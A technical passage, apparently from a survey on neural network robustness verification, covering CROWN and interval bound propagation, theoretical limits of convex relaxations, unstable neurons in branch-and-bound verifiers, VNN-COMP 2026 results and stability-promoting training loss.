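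The number of parts is often far below 2ⁿ, because many combinations of signs are impossible. With two inputs, a first layer of 100 neurons can divide the input plane into at most 5,051 parts. Additional layers can multiply this number, even if they are narrow. For example, two neurons can compute the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it ten times takes 20 neurons and produces 1,024 linear pieces.

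### When CROWN is looser than IBP

CROWN normally gives much tighter bounds than IBP, but IBP's bounds can be tighter on networks trained with IBP. Lyu and colleagues credit this observation to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP.

Lyu and colleagues examined the reversal on an IBP-trained network for CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. CROWN needed more than the 12 GB of memory on their graphics card, so they tested three variants that need less memory: CROWN-IBP, linear bound propagation (LBP) and CROWN-LBP. For each neuron, LBP carries forward two linear functions of the input, one that bounds the neuron's value from below and one from above. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. CROWN-LBP works like CROWN-IBP but uses LBP instead of IBP for the hidden layers.

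The table shows certified accuracy and the average lower bound on the margin (the correct logit minus a wrong one) for two ways of choosing the lower line at unstable neurons.

| Method | Accuracy, CROWN's usual lines | Average bound | Accuracy, flat lower lines | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.90% | 2.13 | 29.90% | 2.13 |
| CROWN-IBP | 14.34% | −12.0 | 29.99% | 2.15 |
| LBP | 0% | −245,860 | 29.95% | 2.13 |
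| CROWN-LBP | 0.01% | −151,630 | 30.02% | 2.15 |

IBP chooses no lines, so its results are the same in both cases. CROWN-IBP and CROWN-LBP treat the output the same way and differ only in their bounds for the hidden layers. Most of the damage must therefore come from the hidden layers, where loose bounds can compound.

The cause is CROWN's area-minimizing choice of lower line. If u is larger than |l|, CROWN uses the lower bound h ≥ z, which falls to l at the left end of the interval, whereas IBP's lower bound after a ReLU is never below zero. CROWN's line is closer to the ReLU than IBP's bound for positive z but further away for negative z, so neither is better everywhere.

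A network with one neuron per layer shows how the error can grow. Let the input lie in [−1, 2], and let each layer apply a ReLU and then double the result. After ten layers, the true minimum is 0, and IBP gives exactly this lower bound. CROWN's usual rule bounds each ReLU's output h below by its input z (h ≥ z), so the lower bound doubles at every layer, from −1 at the input to −1,024 after the tenth layer.

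Lyu and colleagues prove that flat lower lines, h ≥ 0, prevent the reversal. They treat IBP as CROWN with two horizontal lines, at the heights ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), and use an earlier result that CROWN's bounds never loosen when both lines move closer to the activation function over the whole interval. At an unstable neuron, the flat lower line is the same as IBP's, and the triangle's sloping upper line is never above IBP's horizontal one. So with these lines, CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP, which is at least as tight as both LBP and CROWN-IBP. Those two are in turn at least as tight as IBP.

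On a normally trained classifier for handwritten digits, Lyu and colleagues usually got tighter bounds with CROWN's own rule than with flat lines. The guarantee brought little benefit on the IBP-trained network, where certified accuracy rose by only 0.12 percentage points. Most of that network's neurons are always inactive, and CROWN and IBP use the same lines for these neurons.

Tang's proof that relaxing more layers can make a bound worse relies on a similar weakness, although it concerns parallel lines. Only the first layer of Tang's network has unstable neurons, and flat lower lines in that layer would give the same lower bounds as IBP. Tang's result is therefore consistent with the theorem of Lyu and colleagues.

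## Limits that no choice of weights removes

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds, like the rotation networks with 45-degree and 90-degree steps. Loose bounds on one network therefore don't show that the function itself is hard to bound. We need to separate three claims:

- Some network has loose bounds.
- Every network that computes a certain function has loose bounds.
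- The networks that training produces have loose bounds.

Theorems exist for the first two claims. The third depends on what training does to the weights.

### Networks with nearly exact interval bounds

IBP can be almost exact for any continuous function if we can choose the network, as Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the set. Since a box can be a single point, the network's output is also within δ of f everywhere, which is the classical universal approximation theorem.

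A simple function shows how much the choice of network matters. Let f(x) be 1 for x ≤ 0, 0 for x ≥ 1, and 1 − x in between. Two networks that compute it are

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

On the interval [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. IBP returns [−1, 2] for the first network because it does not account for the cancellation between the two ReLUs. For the second network, it returns exactly [0, 1] because the outer ReLU sets negative values to zero.

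The general construction also relies on cutting off values. Baader and colleagues divide the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build a small network for each slice that should output 1 where f is above the slice and 0 where f is below it. They lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighboring points. For every box on the grid where f is above the slice, they add a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points. A ReLU then cuts off the sum of the bumps at 1.

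IBP may greatly overestimate the sum of thousands of bumps, but after the cut each slice has an interval within [0, 1], so it adds at most δ/2 to the final error. Most slices add no error, because IBP gives exactly 1 or 0 if f is well above or below the slice on the whole input box, and the interval [0, 1] is exact if f passes all the way through the slice. Only the slices near the true minimum and maximum can add error.

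### The size of the construction

These networks can be very large because each slice may need a bump for every box in the grid. With m inputs and M grid cells per side, there are up to (M(M + 1)/2)^m boxes. The original bump has 10m − 3 ReLUs in about 3 + log₂ m layers. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) reduced the bump to 4m + 2 ReLUs in four layers and extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*.

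Suppose f has two inputs between 0 and 1, its values span an interval of length 1, and it never changes by more than the larger of the two input changes. For δ = 0.1, the original construction needs 20 slices and 20 grid cells per side, which gives 44,100 boxes per slice and a network of up to 15 million ReLUs. Greater accuracy requires more neurons but no additional layers. For a small color image with 3,072 inputs, even a grid with only two cells per side has about 10^1,466 boxes.

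A cleverer construction might need fewer neurons, but Wang and colleagues proved that no efficient method works in general. Imagine a fast method that turns any network with outputs between 0 and 1 into one whose IBP bounds are within δ of the original network's true range. Running IBP once on the new network would then give the approximate range of the old one. Wang and colleagues show that finding this range is NP-hard for every δ below ½. (For δ ≥ ½ it is trivial, because the answer "½" is always close enough.)

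The proof translates a logical formula into a network. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network's maximum is above ½ + δ, and otherwise it is at most ½ − δ. Even a rough estimate of the maximum, accurate only to within δ, would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem. This is a worst-case result about converting arbitrary networks, and it leaves open whether training can find an easily bounded network for a particular task.

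### Three points that intervals cannot fully separate

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) found a limit of IBP that applies to ReLU networks of every size and shape. Their dataset has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labeled negative and 0 labeled positive. The sign of the network's output is its prediction.

Neighboring points are 2 apart, so intervals around them can have any radius below 1 without touching. A network is completely robust if its output has the correct sign on all of these intervals, and completely provable if IBP also proves this. Mirman and colleagues show that a completely robust network with one hidden layer exists for any finite set of labeled points on a line, but no ReLU network is completely provable on their three points.

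The function 1 − |x| is completely robust on this dataset. We can write it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On [−r, r] its true minimum is 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. The IBP lower bound is 1 − 2r, so the proof fails from r = 0.5 onward. A steeper function does better:

1 − ReLU(kx − k + 1) − ReLU(−kx − k + 1)

This function equals 1 around the middle point and falls to 0 at −1 and 1 with slope k. IBP proves the middle point robust for every radius below 1 − 1/(2k), and the outer points robust for every radius below 1.

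| Slope k | IBP proves the middle point for radii below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.995 |

We can get as close to 1 as we like, but no value of k covers every radius.

The proof that no other network can do so starts from the points −1 and 1, where the positive and negative regions meet. A completely robust network is continuous, so its output must be 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. The IBP bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore include 0, although the true outputs on that interval are all positive.

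The argument works backward from the network's output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values plus a constant. If the output is 0 at inputs −1 and 1, it is also 0 at the midpoint between the two vectors of hidden values. The network may never reach this midpoint, but the IBP box contains it, even for an input interval slightly shorter than [−1, 1]. If a hidden neuron has different values at −1 and 1, its midpoint value lies strictly between them, so its bounds for the slightly shorter interval still contain that value. If the values are equal, the same argument applies to that neuron, one layer earlier.

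A year later, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022) described the result as a limit on non-invertible functions, which have the same output for different inputs. Taken literally, this description is too broad, since x₁ + x₂ is non-invertible and IBP is exact on it. The limit applies to functions that take the same value at two inputs but not between them. Every function of one variable that both rises and falls does this. For example, no network that computes |x| can be propagation invariant.

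### Why the two theorems are compatible

The approximation theorem allows a fixed error δ, but complete provability allows none. For a radius r below 1, the function 1 − |x| is at least 1 − r at every point within r of the middle point. If we choose δ smaller than this margin, the theorem provides a network that IBP can prove robust at radius r. As r approaches 1, the margin shrinks to zero, so δ must shrink too. We then need a new network each time, because for any single network IBP's proof fails at some radius below 1.

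The three-point theorem therefore supports the second claim, that every network for a task has inexact bounds, but the failure can be limited to radii extremely close to 1. Robustness tests usually fix the perturbation size ε in advance. If the classes are further apart than the test requires, the theorem does not rule out a proof of robustness.

### Alternating labels and one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1, and require the network to output exactly these values at the points. The network is provably α-robust if IBP proves the correct sign everywhere within a distance α of each point. For α between 0 and 1, no such network is provably α-robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, however wide it is. This rules out 9 or more points for α = 0.5 and 25 or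 more for α = 0.1.

The output must move between 1 and −1 over each gap, so its slope must change sign repeatedly. Each change requires some neurons to switch on or off. A ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x, and one that switches off is on for all smaller x. These neurons' slopes largely cancel in the true output, but IBP adds their absolute values. With enough points, the sum at the first or last point exceeds 2/α, and the IBP interval becomes too wide to exclude zero.

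A second hidden layer removes this limit for every α below 1. The network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) is a step that falls from 1 to 0, and IBP gives its exact value wherever it is flat. We can shift and rescale copies of this step to fit one into each gap between the required intervals, using only two ReLUs per gap. Adding and subtracting these steps with weight 2 produces the alternating labels. All the steps are flat on the required intervals, so IBP is exact there for any number of points.

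Here, added depth makes exact bounds possible because the second layer cuts off values before their errors can accumulate. In random networks, by contrast, added depth makes IBP bounds exponentially looser.

### Functions that a relaxation can bound exactly

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies continuous piecewise linear functions, which are the functions that ReLU networks can compute. It examines which of these functions can be computed exactly by at least one network whose bounds are also exact. Bounds are exact when the relaxation returns the true minimum and maximum on every box in the domain.

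In the next table, "yes" means every function of the given kind has such a network, and "no" means some do not. The linear relaxation column assumes that every unstable neuron uses the same lower line, either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z.

| Functions | IBP | Linear relaxation | Triangle | All ReLUs in a layer jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One input, convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
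| One input, any | no | open in 2023 | open in 2023 | yes |
| Several inputs, monotone and convex | no | no | no | not covered |

IBP can bound a monotone function of one input exactly if the network builds it as a sum of steps, because the steps all rise or fall together and reach their extremes at the same ends of the interval. Convex functions such as |x| can fall and then rise, and IBP cannot bound these exactly. For example, if we write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and take x in [−1, 2], IBP gives the range [0, 3]. Linear relaxation with flat lower lines gives the correct range of [0, 2], since the two upper lines add up to (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2 on this interval.

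The triangle is exact for more networks than flat lower lines are. We can also write |x| as −x + 2·ReLU(x). With a flat lower line, the lower bound on [−1, 2] is then −2, but the triangle still gives 0. A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 bends, and the network can use a ReLU facing either way at each bend. The triangle is exact for all 2^(n−1) of these networks, while flat lower lines are exact for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations might therefore give training more good networks to find, if the optimization problems they create can be solved.

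With two inputs, even the triangle fails on the maximum of two numbers. The natural network is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the triangle's upper line gives the bound (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the function's true maximum is 1. This looseness is surprising because the function is monotone, so its values at two corners of the box give its exact range.

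No other ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear, so somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there is a small square in which every neuron is either stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside this square, Baader and colleagues can reduce the network to the one above without loosening its triangle bounds. If the square has side s, the true range has width s and the computed range has width at least 1.5s.

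This result also supports the second claim and gives a minimum relative error. However, the square may be tiny in a large network, which would make the absolute error tiny too. A network that only approximates the maximum can have IBP bounds within any chosen δ, by the approximation theorem.

### Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly

A multi-neuron relaxation can use constraints that link several neurons in a layer. For the maximum of x₁ and x₂, it can add the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to the correct value of 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* shows that, with a suitable network, such a relaxation is exact for the maximum of any number of inputs in [0, 1].

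But even the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation can be arbitrarily loose on other networks. This relaxation uses the smallest convex set that contains all the input-output pairs of each layer, given the set from the layer before. A small network shows how it can fail. For x in [−1, 1], let

- u₁ = ReLU(x)
- u₂ = ReLU(1 − x)
- y = ReLU(u₁ − ReLU(1 − u₂))

The output y is always 0. As x goes from −1 to 1, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 2) to (0, 1) and then to (1, 0). Any convex set that contains this bent path also contains (0.5, 1), the midpoint between its ends. At that midpoint y would be 0.5, so the upper bound on y is at least 0.5. Constraints on later layers can't remove that midpoint, because they have to allow everything in the set they receive. Multiplying the output by 1,000 raises the bound to at least 500, while the true output stays at 0.

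*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* proves that such networks exist for every input polytope with more than one point and every error size. A separate theorem covers relative error, which doesn't depend on the scale of the output weights. For any factor T, some network has a computed range at least T times as wide as its true range.

A relaxation that covers several layers jointly still has this limit unless it covers the whole network. Suppose it covers every group of consecutive layers up to a fixed fraction of the network's depth, such as 90%. We can take a network on which the layer-by-layer relaxation fails and add copying layers, which only output their inputs, between its two halves. With enough copying layers, no group includes layers from both halves, and the same error returns. A five-layer example needs 55 copying layers when the fraction is 90%, counting affine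 and ReLU layers separately as the paper does. A relaxation that covers all layers jointly is exact, but computing it is as hard as exact verification.

These theorems support only the first claim, that some network has loose bounds. Another network that computes the same function often has better bounds. The paper proves that for any network and any one input polytope, adding a clipping step makes the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation exact. The step needs the true minimum and maximum, so it is impractical for finding them.

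The paper presents this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, which cannot be exact for the maximum. But the clipping result concerns one input set, while the theorem about the maximum concerns every box. For one known box, clipping can make even IBP exact. For example, let m = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(m)) still equals the maximum of the inputs, and IBP returns the exact range, [0, 1]. If both inputs lie in [0, 0.5], IBP still returns [0, 1], which is twice as wide as the true range.

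### From possible networks to trained ones

None of these theorems establishes the third claim, because none describes the weights that training finds. Mirman and colleagues still argue that their limits help explain why provably robust classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this because it requires proofs at every radius up to the point where the classes meet, whereas the accuracy gap appears at fixed perturbation sizes. The limit on alternating labels applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer, and the classifiers in question are deeper.

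Baader and colleagues (2019) drew a different conclusion from the approximation theorem. They argued that if an accurate and robust network exists, so does a nearly equivalent one that IBP can verify, and that not finding it means the trained network was too small or the optimizer failed. We cannot tell which from their construction, because it is far too large to build for images and nobody has shown that a network must be that large.

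## How unstable neurons turn loose bounds into verification cost

A verifier cannot replace the network it is given with another that computes the same function. If its first bounds are too loose for a proof, it can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases by fixing the signs of unstable neurons. The time this takes depends on the number of cases, so researchers often use the number of unstable neurons as a rough measure of a problem's difficulty.

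If no neuron is unstable, the network is affine on the whole input set and its bounds are exact. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of signs. The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number of neurons. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

The exact verifier in their experiments turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input z, output h and pre-activation bounds l and u, the program has a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

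- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ t·u
- h ≤ z − l(1 − t)

Setting t = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting t = 1 forces h to equal z. If t can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from this relaxed problem and then splits it by fixing variables at 0 or 1. Stable neurons need no such variable. Loose pre-activation bounds therefore enlarge the triangles and add variables for neurons that are actually stable.

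### A branch-and-bound step

The constant-output network from the discussion of relaxation error is small enough to split by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and it computes

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- c = ReLU(2.5 − a − b)
- y = a + b + c

The output y is always 2.5. Suppose we want to prove that y > 2. The triangle relaxation puts the third neuron's input in [−0.5, 2.5], and relaxing all three neurons with parallel lines gives y ≥ 1.92, so the answer is "unknown". All three neurons appear unstable, which allows up to eight cases.

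The verifier chooses the first neuron and considers each sign of its input separately. In the inactive case, a = 0. Since b is at most 2, the third neuron's input is now at least 0.5, so that neuron is stable. The verifier can replace c with 2.5 − b, which gives y = b + (2.5 − b) = 2.5. This case is finished, even though the second neuron is still unstable.

In the active case, the relaxation still allows a + b to reach 3, so the third neuron appears unstable and the lower bound on y stays at 1.92. The verifier then splits this case on the second neuron. If that neuron is inactive, a + b equals a, which is at most 2. If it is active, a + b equals 2x₁, which is also at most 2. Either way, the third neuron becomes stable and y = 2.5. The proof takes three final cases instead of eight.

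With exact bounds on the third neuron's input, the relaxation gives y = 2.5 without any splits. The first two neurons are truly unstable, but splitting is needed here only because loose bounds make the third neuron appear unstable.

### Overcounting unstable neurons

Xiao and colleagues measured how many neurons only appear unstable in small networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Each network has two convolutional layers and a third, fully connected layer of 100 neurons. They compared counts from their exact verifier, plain interval arithmetic (IBP), and an improved version of interval arithmetic that substitutes formulas for neurons that are always active. The table shows the average number of unstable neurons in the third layer.

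| Network | Exact verifier | Improved intervals | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 31.7 | 43.4 (+36.8%) | 70.0 (+120.5%) |
| ε = 0.1, trained for stability | 14.7 | 19.0 (+29.4%) | 33.5 (+128.5%) |
| ε = 0.2 | 37.9 | 48.9 (+28.9%) | 69.8 (+84.0%) |
| ε = 0.3 | 40.7 | 46.0 (+12.9%) | 48.3 (+18.5%) |

The largest overcounts for the two interval methods come from different networks. All three methods agree in the first layer because IBP is exact there. Plain intervals overcount by at most 1.7% in the second layer, so almost all of the apparent instability arises in the third. In the first row of the table, plain intervals count about 38 extra neurons as unstable, which could multiply the number of cases by 2^38, or about 270 billion, in the worst case.

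The true overcounts may be higher still, because some of the neurons in the first column may also be stable. The exact verifier is exact about the output, but Xiao and colleagues had it compute pre-activation bounds with linear programs, and those bounds can also be loose. Xiao and colleagues report that these bounds took longer to compute than interval bounds but made the mixed-integer program easier to solve.

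### Measured shares of unstable neurons

The MNIST networks have 3,136 ReLUs in the first layer, 1,568 in the second and 100 in the third. Before verification, Xiao and colleagues removed ReLUs that were active for fewer than 10% of the training images or inactive for fewer than 10% of them. The percentages below are relative to the original layer sizes.

| ε | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total | Average solve time |
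|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 (2%) | 185 (12%) | 32 (32%) | 278 | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 17 (0.6%) | 143 (9%) | 38 (38%) | 198 | 9.4 s |
| 0.3 | 37 (1.2%) | 83 (5%) | 41 (41%) | 161 | 11.8 s |

The share of unstable neurons rises from layer to layer in every network. We would expect this if looseness accumulates with depth, but the third layer is also the only fully connected one, so depth may not be the only reason. The total falls as ε increases because each row is a different network, adversarially trained for its own ε.

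Training greatly affects the share of neurons that are unstable. At ε = 0.1, adversarial training alone left 1,518 of the 4,804 neurons unstable, or 32%. Adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights reduced this to 505, or 11%. In networks of the same design for CIFAR-10, which have 6,244 neurons, 6% were unstable at ε = 2/255 and 11% at 8/255. Zhou and colleagues mention 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons in a network with the same layer sizes, which is 13% to 26%. In the normally trained network of Lyu and colleagues, more than 95% were unstable. The share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training method, the perturbation size and the bounding method.

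### Why the count is an imperfect guide

In the last table, the number of unstable neurons falls by 42% from the first row to the last, but the average solve time almost doubles. Other results from Xiao and colleagues also show the two moving apart. Setting very small weights to zero left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, at 503 instead of 505, but cut the average solve time from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds. Zero weights remove terms from the linear constraints, which makes each case faster to solve. Among the networks they trained for stability, one for CIFAR-10 had 54 unstable neurons and took 22.3 seconds on average, while one for MNIST had 102 and took only 2.8. (All these averages count a timeout as 120 seconds.)

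Xiao and colleagues found that solve time correlated strongly with the number of unstable neurons, but some problems with few unstable neurons still took a long time. They left the reasons as an open question.

Unstable neurons are not equally important. One with a small relaxation gap or little influence on the output may never need to be split. Splitting an early neuron can stabilize many later ones, but it can also have almost no effect, as in the deeper networks of Anderson and colleagues.

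The correct logit's lead over the others also matters, because a large lead can make splits unnecessary even when many neurons are unstable. The number of unstable neurons doesn't reflect any of these factors, so verifiers use other scores to decide which neurons to prioritize. Zhou and colleagues, for example, rank neurons by an estimate of how much refining each one would tighten the final bounds.

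### Looking for stable neurons during the search

NeuralSAT is a verifier that borrows its search method from SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It uses a true-or-false variable to represent whether each neuron is active. When its bounds rule out a counterexample for some combination of neuron states, it records a logical constraint that can also eliminate other parts of the search.

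*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriStable, which extends NeuralSAT with a step that looks for stable neurons during the search. At selected points, VeriStable builds a mixed-integer program with the neuron states fixed so far. It then ranks the remaining neurons by how close either end of their interval is to zero and tries to tighten the bounds of the highest-ranked ones, starting with the end nearer to zero. If that end reaches zero, the neuron is stable and needs no split.

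In VeriStable's worked example, which uses a network with four hidden neurons, the initial bounds put one neuron's input in [−0.16, 0.9]. Tightening raises the lower end to 0, so the neuron is always active. It also improves the lower bound on the margin between the two outputs from −0.166 to −0.094. Because this bound is still negative, VeriStable has to split on another neuron, but it verifies one of the two resulting cases immediately, with a lower bound of 0.0001.

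Duong and colleagues tested each part of VeriStable on 51 difficult MNIST problems with a 900-second limit. Besides the check for stable neurons, they added parallel processing of many cases and restarts, which begin the search again in a different order but keep the information already gathered.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| with stability | 6 | 833 s |
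| with parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| with parallel search and stability | 38 | 431 s |
| with all three | 48 | 330 s |

Stability detection alone solved only two more problems, but it solved 24 more when combined with parallel search. Duong and colleagues explain that stable neurons narrow the search tree, so a fixed number of parallel cases covers more of it. VeriStable found most stable neurons early in the search, where each one removes a large part of the tree.

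α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, solved 40 of the same problems. This comparison favors VeriStable, because Duong and colleagues excluded every problem that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier could solve within 200 seconds. The comparison between versions of VeriStable does not have this bias.

### Using each split to tighten other bounds

Most verifiers leave pre-activation bounds fixed after a split. Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, updates them with little computation by treating each split as a constraint on the network's inputs.

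Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and the verifier splits on a neuron with the input x₁ + x₂ − 1. In the active case, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be at least 0, so the verifier can shrink the input box to a quarter of its area. Zhou and colleagues call this way of shrinking the box relaxed clipping. A second neuron has the input 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which ranges over [−3.5, 2.5] on the original box. On the smaller box the minimum is −0.5, so the neuron still appears unstable.

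Their second method, complete clipping, applies the constraint to the neuron directly. In the active case, 1 − x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so adding β times this expression to the neuron's input can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. The minimum of the sum over the original box is therefore a sound lower bound:

β − 0.5 − |2 − β| − |1 − β|

At β = 0 this is the original bound of −3.5. Its maximum is 0.5, at β = 2, so the second neuron is stable. For a single constraint, the best β always gives the exact minimum over the remaining inputs, and the verifier can find that β by sorting the points where the absolute values change slope. Deeper neurons are not linear functions of the input, so the verifier uses the linear bounds it computed for them at the start.

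Zhou and colleagues report that, for a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per case, while updating them on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds. They added complete clipping to β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, and to BICCOS, which also infers extra constraints from cases it has already solved. The next table shows how many properties complete clipping helped prove on four benchmarks that require splits on ReLUs.

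| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

The gains are consistent but modest. Zhou and colleagues' most striking result is a 96% reduction in the number of cases, from 142 million to 5.3 million, on a control problem where the verifier splits the input box instead of the neurons. The total time fell by only 27%, because clipping itself takes time. On another benchmark with input splits, complete clipping halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

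### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the latest annual competition, whose results Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN came first, and Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, was a close second. Both combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

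The benchmark relusplitter adds unstable neurons to existing networks without changing the functions they compute. One way to do this uses the identity

z = r + ReLU(z − r) − ReLU(r − z)

which holds for any number r. If r lies inside the range of z, two unstable neurons can replace a stable, active one. The benchmark has 120 problems, some on original networks and some on modified ones, with three times as long a time limit for the latter.

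A second benchmark, challenging_certified_training, contains 60 problems from six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and then chose problems of varied difficulty. α,β-CROWN had timed out on 18 of the 60.

| Tool | relusplitter: proofs | relusplitter: counterexamples | Certified training: proofs | Certified training: counterexamples |
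|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 | 27 | 11 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 22 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 0 | 11 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It matched the best tools at finding counterexamples on both benchmarks but proved far fewer properties, which shows how much the others gained from going beyond a single set of bounds. The two leading tools solved every problem in relusplitter, including those with added unstable neurons. The published totals combine original and modified networks, so they don't show how much longer verification took because of the added neurons.

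The worst case of 2^k is also far from typical. Another benchmark consists of random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks with up to 700 hidden neurons. Four tools solved all 100 problems, although ordinary SAT solvers also solve formulas of this size easily.

The largest network on which any tool proved a property was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. The deepest network whose layers Ladner and colleagues list has 19 convolutional and 2 linear layers and classifies small color images into 100 classes. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties, 100 each for this network and a slightly shallower one, so at least 27 of the proofs were for the deeper network. Both networks had been trained with CROWN bounds, which made them easier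 to verify.

The certified-training networks are much smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 22 of their 60 problems undecided. In the proposer's earlier runs, 2,994 of 60,000 problems timed out. Running those 2,994 problems one after another would take about 35 days. Each network in these runs has a wider counterpart, so the runs can also be used to compare widths.

| Images and ε | Certified accuracy, standard width | Certified accuracy, wide | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wide |
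|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% | 60.28% | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% | 34.60% | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% | 28.35% | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Extra width more than doubled the timeouts in the first row and increased them by 70% in the last, but made no difference in the second. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but we can't tell which network is more robust because the timeouts leave overlapping ranges. The wide network is robust on 60.3% of images if every timeout counts as a failure and 74.6% if every timeout counts as a success, compared with 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network.

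## Training that keeps ReLU neurons stable

Unstable neurons slow verification, and training can reduce their number. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2018 by adding a penalty for instability to the training loss.

### The penalty and its gradient

For a neuron with pre-activation bounds l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

which they call RS loss, for ReLU stability. The product l·u is positive if the bounds have the same sign and negative if the neuron is unstable. Since tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the penalty is close to −1 for an interval far from zero and close to 1 for an interval that extends far to both sides. A simple count of unstable neurons would not work as a penalty, because small changes in the weights usually leave the count unchanged and so give gradient descent no direction.

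For an unstable neuron, gradient descent pushes the lower bound l up and the upper bound u down. The gradient's magnitude is u·s for l and |l|·s for u, where s = 1 − tanh²(1 + l·u), so the bound nearer to zero is pushed harder. For the interval [−0.2, 1], the gradient is five times as large for l as for u, so the neuron tends to become always active.

| Pre-activation bounds | Penalty | Pull on each bound |
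|---|---|---|
| [−0.1, 0.1] | −0.76 | 0.04 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.64 | 0.30 |
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| [−4, 4] | 1.000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |

For wide intervals, the gradient of the RS loss is almost zero because tanh is nearly flat there. RS loss therefore has little effect on the neurons with the loosest bounds.

### Where the bounds come from

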